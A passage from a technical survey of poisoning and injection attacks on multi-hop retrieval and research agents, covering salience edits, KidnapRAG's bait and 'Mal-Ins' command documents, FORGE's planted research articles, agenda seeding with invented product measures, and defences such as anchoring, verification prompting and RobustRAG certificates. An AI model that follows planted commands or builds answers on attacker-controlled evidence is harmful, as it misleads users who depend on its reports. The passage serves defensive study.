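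Here $Q$ is the user's question, $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the system's memory after $t$ searches, and $R(q)$ is the set of passages the retriever returns for query $q$. Text that an outsider gets into the memory can change the next query, which determines what text enters the memory after that. The chance of retrieval, $r$, can therefore change from one query to the next, and a page that the retriever would never return for the first query can rank first for the third.

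### One wrong name in the chain

Suppose a company called Corvane makes the Norvik heart pump, but a planted page leads the system to answer "Halden Medical" after its first search. The table compares the two runs, using invented names.

| Search | Without the planted page | With the planted page |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who makes the Norvik heart pump? | Corvane | Halden Medical |
| 2. Who founded that company? | Searches for Corvane, finds Ines Moreau | Searches for Halden, finds Jonas Brekke |
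| 3. Where was the founder born? | Searches for Moreau, finds Lyon | Searches for Brekke, finds Bergen |

The attacker needed only one page in the first search. The pages about Halden's founder and his birthplace are genuine, so a user who checks the last two citations will find nothing wrong. Passing only short answers between steps doesn't prevent this, because a company's name is a short answer.

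Many systems cannot recover from such a mistake. *GRASP* (2026) describes one that answers sub-questions in order, with a separate agent for each. An agent can repeat its own search, but later agents cannot revise an accepted answer. If that answer is wrong, the remaining agents still use their full token budgets on a chain that can no longer be correct.

A planner can choose the wrong sub-question even without an attacker. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gives an example in which the system had to identify a man's paternal grandmother. The planner, a small model called Qwen3-1.7B, wrote a first sub-question to identify his mother instead of his father. The system retrieved accurate facts at every step but still gave the wrong answer. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the planner and the same small model running the searches, the system answered correctly.

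An attacker may be able to misdirect the agent using only true statements. In *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Wikipedia pages to make a plausible but wrong entity stand out more than the right one. They moved sentences, changed the formatting, added or removed words that express certainty, and inserted true sentences. In their main example, the agent must find the drug that reverses the active ingredient of Pradaxa, a blood thinner. The correct answer is idarucizumab, but the edited page opens with a true statement about warfarin, another blood thinner, and vitamin K, which reverses it. The agent then follows warfarin and answers "vitamin K".

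They tested this on 144 three-hop questions about finance and medicine, using the 2025 model GPT-5.1. After reading an edited page, the agent searched for the wrong thing in 83.3% of runs. The test favoured the attacker, who could watch the agent's searches and revise the pages up to six times, changing as much as 30% of the text. Every question also had at least two plausible wrong entities on its pages. Because each run ended at the first wrong search, the figure measures how often the agent's search went wrong, not how often its final answer was wrong.

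Each additional hop or search gives the attacker another place to cause an error. If planted text had a 30% chance of changing the answer at each of three independent hops, at least one hop would go wrong about 66% of the time. This assumes the system retrieves planted text at every hop, so the 66% figure overstates the risk from a single page.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate to 15.3% by shuffling each page's sentences, stripping the formatting and removing words such as "definitively" before the model read the page. An attacker who knew about this defense still succeeded 23.6% of the time. The method removes misleading emphasis, so it probably won't help against a page that states the wrong maker without emphasis. Shuffling could also damage passages whose order matters, such as instructions.

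### KidnapRAG: keeping the agent on planted pages

An agent that reads one bad passage can often recover, because its next search returns to the original question. KidnapRAG, an attack that Choi and colleagues published in July 2026, is designed to prevent this recovery with three kinds of document.

A bait document matches one of the agent's early queries, claims that something in the question is invalid or out of date, and recommends a search for an invented term. For the Norvik question, the bait might say that the pump's name is no longer valid and send the agent to a made-up product register. Chain-link documents contain the invented term, give the agent a reason to continue, and recommend further searches, each leading to the next planted document. A final document, which Choi and colleagues call Mal-Ins (for "malicious instruction"), tells the agent what to answer.

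No genuine page contains the invented term, so a search for it returns planted pages even if the attacker hasn't tuned their text. The attacker can also reuse the chain-link and final documents, and only has to write new bait for each question.

The attack is "black-box", meaning that the attacker can publish pages but has no access to the model, its instructions or the retriever. In the main tests, however, the attacker could ask the system the target question beforehand and see its search queries. For each query, the attacker planted five documents that began with that query. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the search engine would index the planted pages.

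The experiments used two agent frameworks: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning, searching and reading the results, and WebThinker, which works similarly but is built for reasoning models. The table shows how often the output contained the attacker's chosen answer, which was the same harmful text for every question.

| Framework and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
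| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 39% | 66% | 54% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 64% | 78% | 62% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% | 57% | 46% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% | 53% | 39% |

*PoisonedRAG* never exceeded 10% in the same settings. An attack that combined several older tricks for planting commands reached 46% on MuSiQue with Qwen2.5, but no more than 4% with either WebThinker model. Poor retrieval can't explain these low scores, because every attack used documents tuned to the same queries in the same way. The agents mostly identified the planted text as conflicting with their task and kept searching.

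The attack was much more successful when spread over several searches. When Choi and colleagues merged the three kinds of document into one, success on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 12% with Qwen2.5 and from 51% to 6% with QwQ. Without the final document, the attacker's answer never appeared, but Qwen2.5's accuracy still dropped from 68% to 24%. An attacker can therefore keep the agent from answering correctly just by leading it away from the question.

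Adding chain-link steps usually made the attack more successful, up to a point. With QwQ on HotpotQA, the success rate rose from 19% with no chain-link step to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four. The HotpotQA results in the table use the number of steps that worked best with each model, so an attacker who couldn't try several numbers would probably do worse.

Hiding the agent's search queries also helped, but not enough. When the attacker couldn't see them, success with WebThinker ranged from 23% to 38%.

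Three existing defences gave uneven results on HotpotQA. The sandwich defence repeats the user's task after the retrieved text, spotlighting marks that text as data, and RAGDefender filters out suspicious passages. With QwQ, each defence reduced the attack's success rate from 51% to 18% or less. With Llama, spotlighting reduced it from 64% to 22%, but the sandwich defence had no effect. With Qwen2.5, the attack's success rate was higher with RAGDefender (47%) than without any defence (39%).

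These four models date from 2024 and 2025, and the planted documents contain explicit commands styled as system messages. Models from late 2026 are much better at ignoring such text, so the same documents would probably succeed far less often against them. Later attacks also send the agent to search for an invented term, but they do it without commands.

Some attackers may try to run up the operator's costs rather than change the answer. Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker can do this by leading an agent into extra rounds of searching, and that this is hard to detect because research agents are supposed to dig deeper. Only one of the 34 studies they reviewed measured attacks on cost.

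### FORGE: planting a line of research

FORGE, an attack by Pan and colleagues from July 2026, targets agents that write long reports. It plants articles rather than commands, and the articles make a false account of a subject look worth investigating.

The main tests used gpt-researcher, an open-source agent. It searches for the user's question $q$ and passes the first results, $\mathcal{D}^{(0)}$, to a planner $\mathcal{L}_s$, which writes a list of subtasks:

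$$\mathcal{T}^* = \mathcal{L}_s(q, \mathcal{D}^{(0)})$$

If those results include planted articles, the list may contain a subtask $\hat{t}$ that fits the attacker's story. In one example, the user asks about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted articles say that the usual magnetic approach has failed and that "sonofusion" is replacing it, so the planner adds a subtask about sonofusion.

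The agent then searches for each subtask separately. In the tests, each document $d$ received the score

$$\text{score}(d, t) = \alpha\,\text{BM25}(d, t) + (1 - \alpha)\cos(\phi(d), \phi(t))$$

where $t$ is the subtask, $\phi$ is the embedding model and $\alpha$ is 0.4. A subtask about sonofusion shares both words and meaning with the planted articles, so they rank highly. A second model, $\mathcal{L}_m$, turns the results into a partial report:

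$$\hat{s} = \mathcal{L}_m(\hat{t}, \mathcal{D}^*_{\hat{t}})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}^*_{\hat{t}}$ is the set of documents retrieved for the subtask. The partial report $\hat{s}$ goes into the final report and, if the user has asked for deeper research, also starts another round of planning and searching.

The articles are written to survive this process. Each begins with an uncontroversial fact and argues step by step towards one claim. Later articles cite the conclusions of earlier ones, so that they look like several sources that agree.

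### Measuring damage to a report

A long report can repeat part of the attacker's story without accepting all of it, so Pan and colleagues created a severity score called PRISM. A model extracts 30 claims from the report, assigns each a type, and decides whether it matches a claim in the planted articles. The score is

$$\text{PRISM} = \frac{\sum_{c} \text{infected}(c)\, w(\tau(c))}{\sum_{c} w(\tau(c))}$$

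where $\text{infected}(c)$ is 1 if claim $c$ matches and 0 if it doesn't, $\tau(c)$ is the claim's type, and $w$ is the weight of that type. The weights are 4 for factual claims, 5 for recommendations, 6 for comparative judgements, 7 for claims about causes, and 8 for framing claims, which shape how the reader sees the whole subject.

In a report with one claim of each type, the weights add up to 30. One infected framing claim would give a score of 27%, and one infected factual claim would give 13%. PRISM therefore measures how much of a report is affected, not how often the attack succeeds. Human reviewers agreed with the model's decisions about infection 95% of the time. Nobody has tested the chosen weights on readers, although other weightings produced the same general trends.

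When five planted articles competed with real web results, the average score over 25 questions was 26.4%. It was highest for questions about future trends (35.1%) and lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%), where the report's structure leaves less room for a new story. When the articles were in the agent's own document store, with no competing web pages, two or three were enough for a similar score. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4.1 and o4-mini, all from 2024 or 2025.

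### The plan matters more than the number of planted pages

Planting more articles could do damage by changing the list of subtasks or by making planted articles appear more often in later search results. Pan and colleagues separated the two effects by saving lists of subtasks from earlier runs and reusing them with different numbers of planted articles in the later searches. The table shows the average PRISM score over the 25 questions.

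| Subtasks taken from a run with | One planted article in later searches | Five planted articles in later searches |
|---|---|---|
| One planted article | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted articles | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the mildly affected list, going from one article to five made no difference, because the searches were rarely about anything the extra articles covered. With the heavily affected list, even one article produced a higher score. The bottom-right condition closely resembles the main test, which gave 26.4%, so differences of about three points probably don't mean much. The gap between the rows is much larger.

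This is the best evidence in these studies that steering the plan does damage of its own. It also explains why filtering later search results may help little if the first results have already shaped the subtasks.

In a separate test with three planted articles, the PRISM score stayed between 13% and 16% as the number of research rounds increased, but infected factual claims replaced infected framing claims. After two rounds, a report on industrial policy called market neutrality a myth and a strategic weakness. After four rounds, a report on the same question said that government-built clusters raise patent output per worker by 250%. A reader can recognise the first statement as an opinion, but the second looks like a finding. Because the score gives factual claims half the weight of framing claims, a steady score suggests that the number of infected claims rose.

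### Reminding the planner of the question

Pan and colleagues propose a simple defence called root-query anchoring. The system stores the user's original question and adds it to the planner's prompt whenever the planner writes subtasks or proposes follow-up questions. The system also instructs the planner to keep new questions tied to the original one.

On ten questions, anchoring reduced the PRISM score from 38.5% to 18.3%. (The undefended score is higher than the full set's 26.4% because these ten questions were more vulnerable.) Three older defences reduced it less: paraphrasing to 24.6%, retrieving 20 documents to 23.9%, and a perplexity filter to 29.3%. Anchoring also raised an automated measure of report quality from 0.50 to 0.62, probably because the reports stayed closer to what the user had asked.

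Anchoring also reduced the score on two other agents, from 7.5% to 4.0% on Perplexica and from 15.9% to 6.6% on DeerFlow, but the scores varied so much between questions that the size of the benefit is uncertain. The quality scores come from attacked runs, so they don't show whether anchoring prevents useful exploration when there is no attack.

Anchoring is designed to stop the agent from drifting off the subject, so it doesn't address a false bridge entity that stays on it. If the system has accepted that Halden makes the Norvik pump, "Who founded Halden Medical?" is the right next question, and reminding the planner of the original wording provides no basis for a different one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also get planted articles past this defence by keeping them close to the user's question.

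### Agenda seeding: changing what counts as best

When a user asks for a recommendation, an attacker can change the criteria instead of the facts. Luo and colleagues call this agenda seeding and tested it as part of 3,520 simulated research runs.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent which heart pump to buy. A planted buying guide recommends the same pump as every other source, but adds that most reviews overlook an important measure, the "flow recovery index". The guide doesn't mention the attacker's pump. If the agent searches for the index, it finds a planted laboratory report in which the attacker's pump scores far higher than the others. The attacker invented the measure, so no honest page contradicts the report.

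The test covered 20 types of consumer product, such as robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes. For each type, Luo and colleagues invented five products and scored them on four ordinary criteria. One product led on three of the criteria and was the correct recommendation. The attacker promoted the product that ranked third. The agent wrote three initial queries, read the results, then wrote two or three follow-up queries in each of two further rounds.

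Each attack used three pages on three new websites. For agenda seeding, these were the buying guide, the laboratory report and a technical explanation of the invented measure. For comparison, one attack directly praised the third-ranked product, and another added a command telling AI assistants to recommend it. Each figure in the table comes from 100 runs, pooled over three models.

| Attack | Attacker's product chosen, 18 honest pages | Attacker's product chosen, 6 honest pages | Correct product chosen, 18 and 6 honest pages |
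|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% and 100% |
| Direct promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% and 93% |
| Promotion with a command | 5% | 1% | 94% and 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% and 64% |

Direct promotion failed because it conflicted with honest pages. Agenda seeding avoided that conflict by agreeing with those pages on everything they covered and adding something they did not mention.

The models differed widely. With 18 honest pages, Kimi-K3 chose the attacker's product in 30% of runs, Qwen3.8-Flash in 22.5% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 2.5%. With only six, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5% and DeepSeek's to 7.5%, while Kimi's stayed at 30%. DeepSeek mentioned the invented measure in every report, but the measure rarely decided its ranking. All three models discounted promotion well, so the difference seems to lie in how they judge whether a criterion matters.

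### How much the follow-up searches contributed

The agent searched for the invented measure in 72% of runs with 18 honest pages and 88% of runs with six, so the planted text clearly influenced its queries. But the attack didn't always depend on that influence. With 18 honest pages, the agent first reached the pages about the measure through a follow-up query in 53% of runs and through its ordinary first queries in 40%. With six honest pages, the first queries reached those pages in 82% of runs.

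Limiting Qwen and DeepSeek to one round of searching roughly halved the attack's success and reduced the share of reports that mentioned the measure from 95% to 65%. Removing the buying guide, which contained the hint that led to the follow-up search, reduced success from 12.5% to 10.0% with 18 honest pages and from 27.5% to 18.8% with six. None of these drops in success was large enough to rule out chance. The loop probably strengthens agenda seeding, but the attack can work without it if the planted pages match the user's topic.

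The experiment shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work on a commercial system. The products were fictional, so the models' training data contained nothing about them. One model wrote all the honest pages, and the search engine used plain BM25, which doesn't account for a website's reputation. The researchers also turned off the models' thinking mode. Longer reasoning might produce objections to the new measure or, just as easily, reasons to accept it.

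### Four defences against agenda seeding

Luo and colleagues tested four defences with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each figure in the table comes from 160 runs, half with 18 honest pages and half with six.

| Defence | Correct product chosen, no attack | Correct product chosen, under attack | Attacker's product chosen | Searched for the invented measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% | 75.6% |
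| Command detector | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% | 75.6% |
| Anchoring | 100% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 54.4% |
| Verification prompting | 86.2% | 66.2% | 8.8% | 56.9% |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 78.1% | 15.0% | 74.4% |

The command detector flagged nothing on these pages, but it raised the number of tokens per run by about 69%.

Anchoring made the agent search for the invented measure less often, but the agent chose the attacker's product just as often. This version of anchoring compared each follow-up query with the original question and deleted the least similar ones, whereas the version in FORGE reminded the planner of the original question. With the threshold set to keep about 90% of ordinary follow-up queries, the software deleted only 39% of the searches for the invented measure. In many runs, the agent had already found the planted pages in the first round.

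The result therefore doesn't directly contradict Pan and colleagues' finding. But the version that reminds the planner would probably have trouble with this attack too, since a question about how to compare heart pumps is relevant to which one to buy.

Verification prompting worked best at stopping the attacker. It tells the agent to cross-check its sources, be suspicious of measures that only a few sources or promotional sources mention, and rely on claims that several independent sources support. In a separate 20-run test with Kimi-K3, it reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to zero.

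The defense also led to fewer correct recommendations. Even without an attack, the agent chose the correct product in only 86.2% of runs, and in 76.2% with DeepSeek. It recommended nothing in 12.5% of clean runs and 22.5% of attacked runs. Much of the protection came from giving no answer, which may be acceptable to a hospital choosing a heart pump but would irritate someone choosing a vacuum cleaner.

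Other tests found a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), a prompt that warned about poisoned evidence helped some of the ten models substantially and others very little, and it made the answers to attacked questions less useful for all ten. Cross-checking also needs independent evidence. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do security work, found that retrieving several sources made an agent more likely to reject a planted claim, but that this defence failed when the attacker controlled nearly everything the agent could find. In agenda seeding, the attacker creates this situation on purpose by inventing a measure that no one else has written about.

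Provenance tagging, which Luo and colleagues designed themselves, tracks why the agent ran a search. If a follow-up query depends on a named concept that only one website has mentioned so far, the software tags the query and the pages it finds. It also instructs the agent not to let criteria supported only by those pages decide the answer. A search for "flow recovery index" will return pages that mention it, so these pages don't independently confirm that the index matters.

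Tagging reduced the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 15.0% without losing any correct answers in clean runs. The effect was small because tagging applied in only 21% of attacked runs. When the attacker mentioned the measure on two websites instead of one, the success rate was 17.5% with tagging and 18.8% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Counting websites is a poor test of independence because an attacker can set up another one cheaply.

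Tagging could be more useful for bridge entities. If only one website names Halden as the maker of the Norvik pump, the system could mark the search for Halden's founder, and everything found through it, as dependent on that website, and include this label in the final answer. However, the same label would appear on many correct answers about obscure products, because often only one page covers them.

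### Checking an answer before building on it

The loop can also help the defender if the system uses some of its searches to test what it has found. Repeating the same question is a poor test because it can bring back more copies of the attacker's claim, as *Socrates-RAG* (2026) notes. Its method instead searches for evidence about the premises behind conflicting answers, and declines to answer if it finds nothing decisive.

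For the Norvik pump, the system could look for the company that holds the regulatory approval before it asks who founded Halden. An attacker who planted a page about the maker may not have planted one about the approval. The method works only if the corpus contains decisive, independent evidence and a few extra searches can find it. For a product that hardly anyone has written about, the system would often have to give no answer.

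The best time for this check is before the system accepts the bridge entity, since every later search depends on it. *GRASP* suggests either verifying an answer at that point or letting the system go back and revise its plan. If the system wrote its whole plan before reading anything, planted text couldn't add sub-questions, but the search for the founder would still need a company name from a retrieved page.

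## Combining passages and sub-answers

A question-answering system merges text at two points. Within one search, several passages may answer the same question, and the model has to choose between them. At the end of the run, the system joins its answers to the sub-questions into a final answer. Only the first kind of merging offers any protection against injection. If nine passages name Corvane as the maker of the Norvik pump and one names Halden Medical, the model can go with the majority. It can't do this with the sub-answers for the maker, the founder and the birthplace, because they answer different questions.

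### When the planted sources agree

Comparing sources can expose a false claim, so attackers plant several sources that agree. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker, Apollo-9, and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials for it across the web. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices.

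That paper introduces HAE-GEO, a benchmark that presents the same false claim about an invented brand in three increasingly convincing ways. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions by searching 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones, an average of five planted pages per brand. The number of planted pages was the same at every level, so only their presentation changed. The table gives averages over the ten models for runs in which the agent saw the brand on a planted page. Even "worth considering" counts as a recommendation.

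| Level | Planted pages | Brand recommended, ordinary prompt | Brand recommended, prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal or community posts that simply assert the claim | 43% | 29% |
| 2 | Guides, rankings and reviews that work the claim into ordinary text | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | Official-looking pages with ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback | 51% | 39% |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the brand in 30% of runs at level 1 and 52% at level 3, while Kimi-K3 stayed between 32% and 38% at every level.

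The agents' ability to explain what was wrong with the evidence fell much more sharply. A GPT-5.5 judge scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it recognised claims that it couldn't verify or that only seemed to have independent support. The average score fell from 1.02 at level 1 to 0.33 at level 3. The researchers call this the corroboration trap.

### Checking a claim after accepting it

The warning made agents check more. They found independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs, up from 2%. This share was almost the same at all three levels, so a drop in checking can't explain why agents with the warning recommended the brand more often at level 3.

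The detailed results suggest that agents rarely went back to check a brand they had accepted, but usually dropped it when they found independent evidence. According to the paper's abstract, by contrast, verification rarely leads to recovery. Agents visibly accepted the brand in about 330 runs with the warning, but found independent evidence afterwards in only 23. They then dropped the brand in 17 of those 23 runs (9 of 11 at level 1, 6 of 9 at level 2, and 2 of 3 at level 3). These samples are too small to show whether correction gets harder at higher levels. Because agents so rarely checked, a system that relies on correction may need software that forces a check before the agent builds on an answer.

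With Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary agents that searched step by step still recommended the invented brand less often than a version that ran one search, read the top pages and had to answer. However, they were hardly better at recognising the bad evidence. Turning on the models' reasoning mode also helped. With the ordinary prompt, it reduced recommendations of the brand from 48% to 38% for Kimi and from 50% to 34% for Qwen.

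The extra caution prompted by the warning made questions more expensive to answer, adding an average of 1.8 searches or page visits per question and raising token use by about 25%.

### One controlled result in every search

Over a long run of searches, honest results can dilute a fixed number of planted pages. Breadcrumbing, a 2026 attack that Luo and colleagues review, avoids this by adding one attacker-controlled result to every search. These results support each other, so an agent that follows up on a suspicious claim finds more support for it. According to Luo and colleagues, the attack succeeds significantly more often than a single planted page. They conclude that studies should report how many results an attacker controls in each round, not only the total.

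This requires control over the search results, not just the ability to publish pages. *EcoGEO* (2026) reproduces this in a controlled test where each search returns nine results from Google and one planted page in fifth place. For follow-up searches, the software chooses the planted page that best matches the new query. On the open web, an attacker would have to get a page to rank that high for each search.

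A majority of genuine pages helps only if those pages address the claim in question. If one result in ten is planted, eight searches with ten results each would give the agent 72 genuine results and 8 planted ones. If the planted pages describe an invented product, none of the 72 genuine results will mention it, and all the evidence about the product will come from the attacker.

The planted sources don't need to look related either. Those in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* support the same claim without citing each other, so a check for links between them would find nothing.

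### Answering from each passage separately

When all the passages share one prompt, a planted passage can change how the model treats the others, for example with a claim that they are out of date. To prevent this, RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) divides the retrieved passages into groups, gets a separate answer from each group, and combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one group. In most of the paper's tests, each group was a single passage.

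Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the maker of the Norvik pump. It asks the model the question ten times, with a different passage each time, and tells it to answer "I don't know" if the passage isn't relevant. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer based on it.

Combining the answers is harder than it sounds, because "Corvane" and "Corvane makes the Norvik pump" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG's keyword method extracts the important words and phrases from each answer and counts each of them once per answer. It keeps those whose count reaches the threshold

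$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. In the tests with short answers, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\beta$ was 3, so with ten usable answers a keyword had to appear in at least two. Finally, the model answers the question from the surviving keywords, in alphabetical order, without seeing any passage. A planted passage could repeat "Halden" a hundred times and still add only 1 to the count.

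Keywords lose too much detail for paragraph-long answers, so for these RobustRAG has a decoding method that combines the passages as the model writes. At each step, the model calculates the probabilities of the next token separately for each passage, and the software adds them up. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token's total is ahead of the second's by more than a set amount $\eta$, the software writes the leading token. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would choose without any passages. Unlike the keyword method, which works with any model, this one needs access to the model's token probabilities.

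### What the certificate guarantees

Limiting each passage's influence makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. A simplified example is a multiple-choice question with ten passages, where seven of the separate answers are A and three are B. If an attacker replaces one passage, the worst result is 6 to 4, and A still wins. Replacing two can produce a 5 to 5 tie. The answer is therefore certified against one planted passage but not against two. In general, each replacement can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, so A is safe against $k'$ replacements if

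$$n_A - n_B > 2k'$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of votes. RobustRAG's own calculation is slightly more generous. It assumes that planted passages push out the lowest-ranked honest ones, so the attacker can't choose which votes to remove.

For open questions, the certificate is a lower bound on the quality of the answer. Let $M(r, a)$ be the score of response $r$ when the correct answer is $a$. The certificate is a number $\tau$ such that

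$$M(r, a) \geq \tau \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains every response that an attacker could cause by planting up to $k'$ passages. With the keyword method, the software works out which keywords will always survive, which never can, and which the attacker could push over the threshold. It then generates a response for every possible combination. If there are more than 15 keywords in the last group, it gives up and awards no certificate.

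This guarantee covers both commands and false evidence, and it holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence. Few defences against planted text offer a comparable guarantee. However, if most of the honest pages are wrong, the vote will consistently give a wrong answer. The calculation also requires clean passages and a known correct answer, so it can be used to evaluate a system on test questions but not to tell users which answers to trust.

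An operator can still use the vote margin in a working system to check whether a planted passage could have changed the answer. If answer A wins 7 to 3 and at most one passage is planted, A would have won without the planted passage too. However, it is difficult to know that at most one passage is planted.

Questions about obscure subjects rarely get a certificate. If only two of the ten passages mention the pump's maker, the other eight answers are "I don't know" and the vote is 2 to 0. An attacker who replaces one of the two useful passages can make the vote 1 to 1.

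### The results from 2024

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each dataset, using ten passages from Google Search. The table gives results for the keyword method with one planted passage and Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. For the multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG used a majority vote instead.

| Questions | Correct, no attack | Certified correct | Correct under a planted command |
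|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% | Not reported |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | 71% | 38% | 72% |
| Natural Questions | 61% | 26% | 62% |

When faced with a planted command, the same model without the defence correctly answered only 5% of the short-answer questions from RealtimeQA and 8% of those from Natural Questions. With the defence, the attacker's chosen answer appeared in at most 15% of cases across both models and both attacks in the main tests.

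On RealtimeQA, the system answered 72% of the questions correctly during this attack, but only 38% have a proof that no attack could succeed (last two columns). For the rest, a better attack might work, or the proof method might be too cautious.

Isolation had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack. The largest loss on short answers was 7 percentage points, for the decoding method on RealtimeQA, and putting three passages in each group removed it. But larger groups reduce the number of independent votes, so fewer answers are certified. The system took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, rather than ten times as long, because each of its ten calls processed only one passage.

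### Cheaper methods from 2026

Two methods from 2026 compare vectors instead of asking the main model a separate question about each passage, and this changes what they can guarantee.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first retrieves a few more passages than the system needs. It forms every possible subset of a fixed size $n$ and represents each subset by joining the vectors of its passages. It then looks for the subset whose vector is the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the others. The model receives a weighted average of the passage vectors in that subset, with more weight on passages that resemble the question.

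The honest subsets must be in the majority. If the system retrieves $K$ passages and $\varepsilon$ of them are planted, this requires

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Ten passages form 45 subsets of two. Two planted passages leave 28 clean subsets, enough for a majority, but three leave only 21. With subsets of three, the method tolerates only one planted passage in ten, because a larger subset is more likely to include one. The method can therefore fail even when most passages are clean.

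On MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG answered 71% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. The method avoids the repeated model calls that make RobustRAG slow, but the number of subsets grows quickly. Choosing 5 passages from 20 gives 15,504 subsets, so for larger sets the method has to use a random sample of the subsets.

PRA-RAG has a proven limit on how far planted passages can move the final vector. With Tan and colleagues' approximation, the limit is three times an estimated radius, which the software widens to allow for the planted passages. This is much weaker than a guarantee about the answer, because two passages that differ only in whether they name Corvane or Halden may have very similar vectors. A small movement could therefore still change which company the answer names. The argument that the centre stays among the genuine passages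 also assumes that the planted ones lie apart from them.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, filter the passages before the main model reads them. A separate open-source model processes the question alone, then the question with each passage in turn. The software records how much each passage changes the model's internal state:

$$\delta_i = h_i - h_0$$

Here $h_0$ is the state for the question alone and $h_i$ is the state with passage $i$. All the passages share a subject, so the software subtracts their average change to make their differences clearer. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the passages, which a minority of outliers can't move far. The software discards passages that are far from this point or have little support from their neighbours. The main model receives at most half of the passages, rounded up.

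For ten passages, the method takes 11 runs of the separate model and one call to the main model. Quan and colleagues tested it on three datasets with three model families and report low attack success rates, including against attackers who knew how the filter worked but had no access to the separate model.

Their theorem states that the filter will remove every planted passage if honest passages are in the majority, agree closely with each other, and differ enough from the planted ones in the separate model's internal states. The guarantee depends mostly on the last condition. Quan and colleagues claim only that the method should work when this condition holds, not that it holds for every false document. An honest passage with an unusual but necessary fact could also look like an outlier. A system that splits questions should therefore filter the results of each sub-question separately, or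 the filter might remove passages about the founder because most of the others are about the pump.

### When most of the evidence isn't honest

All three methods assume that most of the relevant evidence is genuine. Xiang and colleagues think this is reasonable for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That is plausible for a popular question, but much less so for one about a little-known product or the invented terms in KidnapRAG and agenda seeding, where the attacker may have written every page that matches the query. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, all the retrieved passages were often planted, so a vote among them would have returned the attacker's answer.

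Luo and colleagues make the same objection to robust aggregation, citing the corroboration trap and Breadcrumbing as attacks designed to break the assumption it relies on. Xiang and colleagues suggest reducing the number of planted passages during retrieval, before the vote. A reranker or a limit on passages from one website could help, though neither prevents an attacker from publishing good text on several sites.

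Answering from each passage in a separate model call has one advantage over cross-checking passages in a shared prompt. The model never sees the two passages of an *InceptionRAG* attack together, and they mislead only in combination. But separate calls also stop the model from combining two legitimate passages, so a question that needs both would get "I don't know" from each call. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that don't require a chain of facts. For harder questions, they suggest splitting the question and applying RobustRAG to each part.

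### Whether the guarantee survives a chain of questions

Splitting the Norvik question gives three searches, for the maker, the founder and the birthplace. The following argument shows when separate certificates would protect the whole chain. Let $a_i$ be the answer to sub-question $i$ when there is no attack, and let a fixed rule write the next query:

$$q_{i+1} = g(Q, a_1, \dots, a_i)$$

If the first answer is certified as exactly "Corvane", an attacker who plants up to $k'$ passages can't change it. The second query is then the same as in a clean run, so a certificate calculated for that query still applies. The same reasoning applies to the third search. These guarantees hold even if the attacker plants up to $k'$ passages for each search, because each search has its own vote.

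This works only if the intermediate answer stays exactly the same. RobustRAG's certificate for short answers doesn't guarantee that, because its scoring accepts any response that contains the correct name. "Corvane" and "Corvane, now part of Halden Medical" would both pass, but the second could make the next search look for Halden instead. One solution is to convert each answer to an entry in a fixed list of companies and certify the entry. Another is to certify the next step for every response the attacker could cause. Three possible responses at each of the first two steps would require checking nine versions of the third query.

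The argument fails if free text is passed between steps or if the planner reads the passages itself, because the attacker can then change the query without changing the answer. It also fails if any step is uncertified, since a certificate for "Where was Ines Moreau born?" is useless if that step has led the system to query Jonas Brekke's birthplace instead.

The newer methods don't solve this problem. PRA-RAG limits how far a vector can move, but the name that goes into the next query can still change. Even when RAGSentinel removes every planted passage, the passages it keeps may differ from those in a clean run, so the model might word its answer differently or give a different one.

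Coverage also shrinks with every step. If each of three steps is certifiable for 70% of questions, and the steps are independent, then all three are certified for

$$0.7^3 \approx 34\%$$

of questions. For four steps, the figure is 24%. If the steps aren't independent, the share for three could be anywhere from 10%, when the uncertified cases never overlap, to 70%, when they always do.

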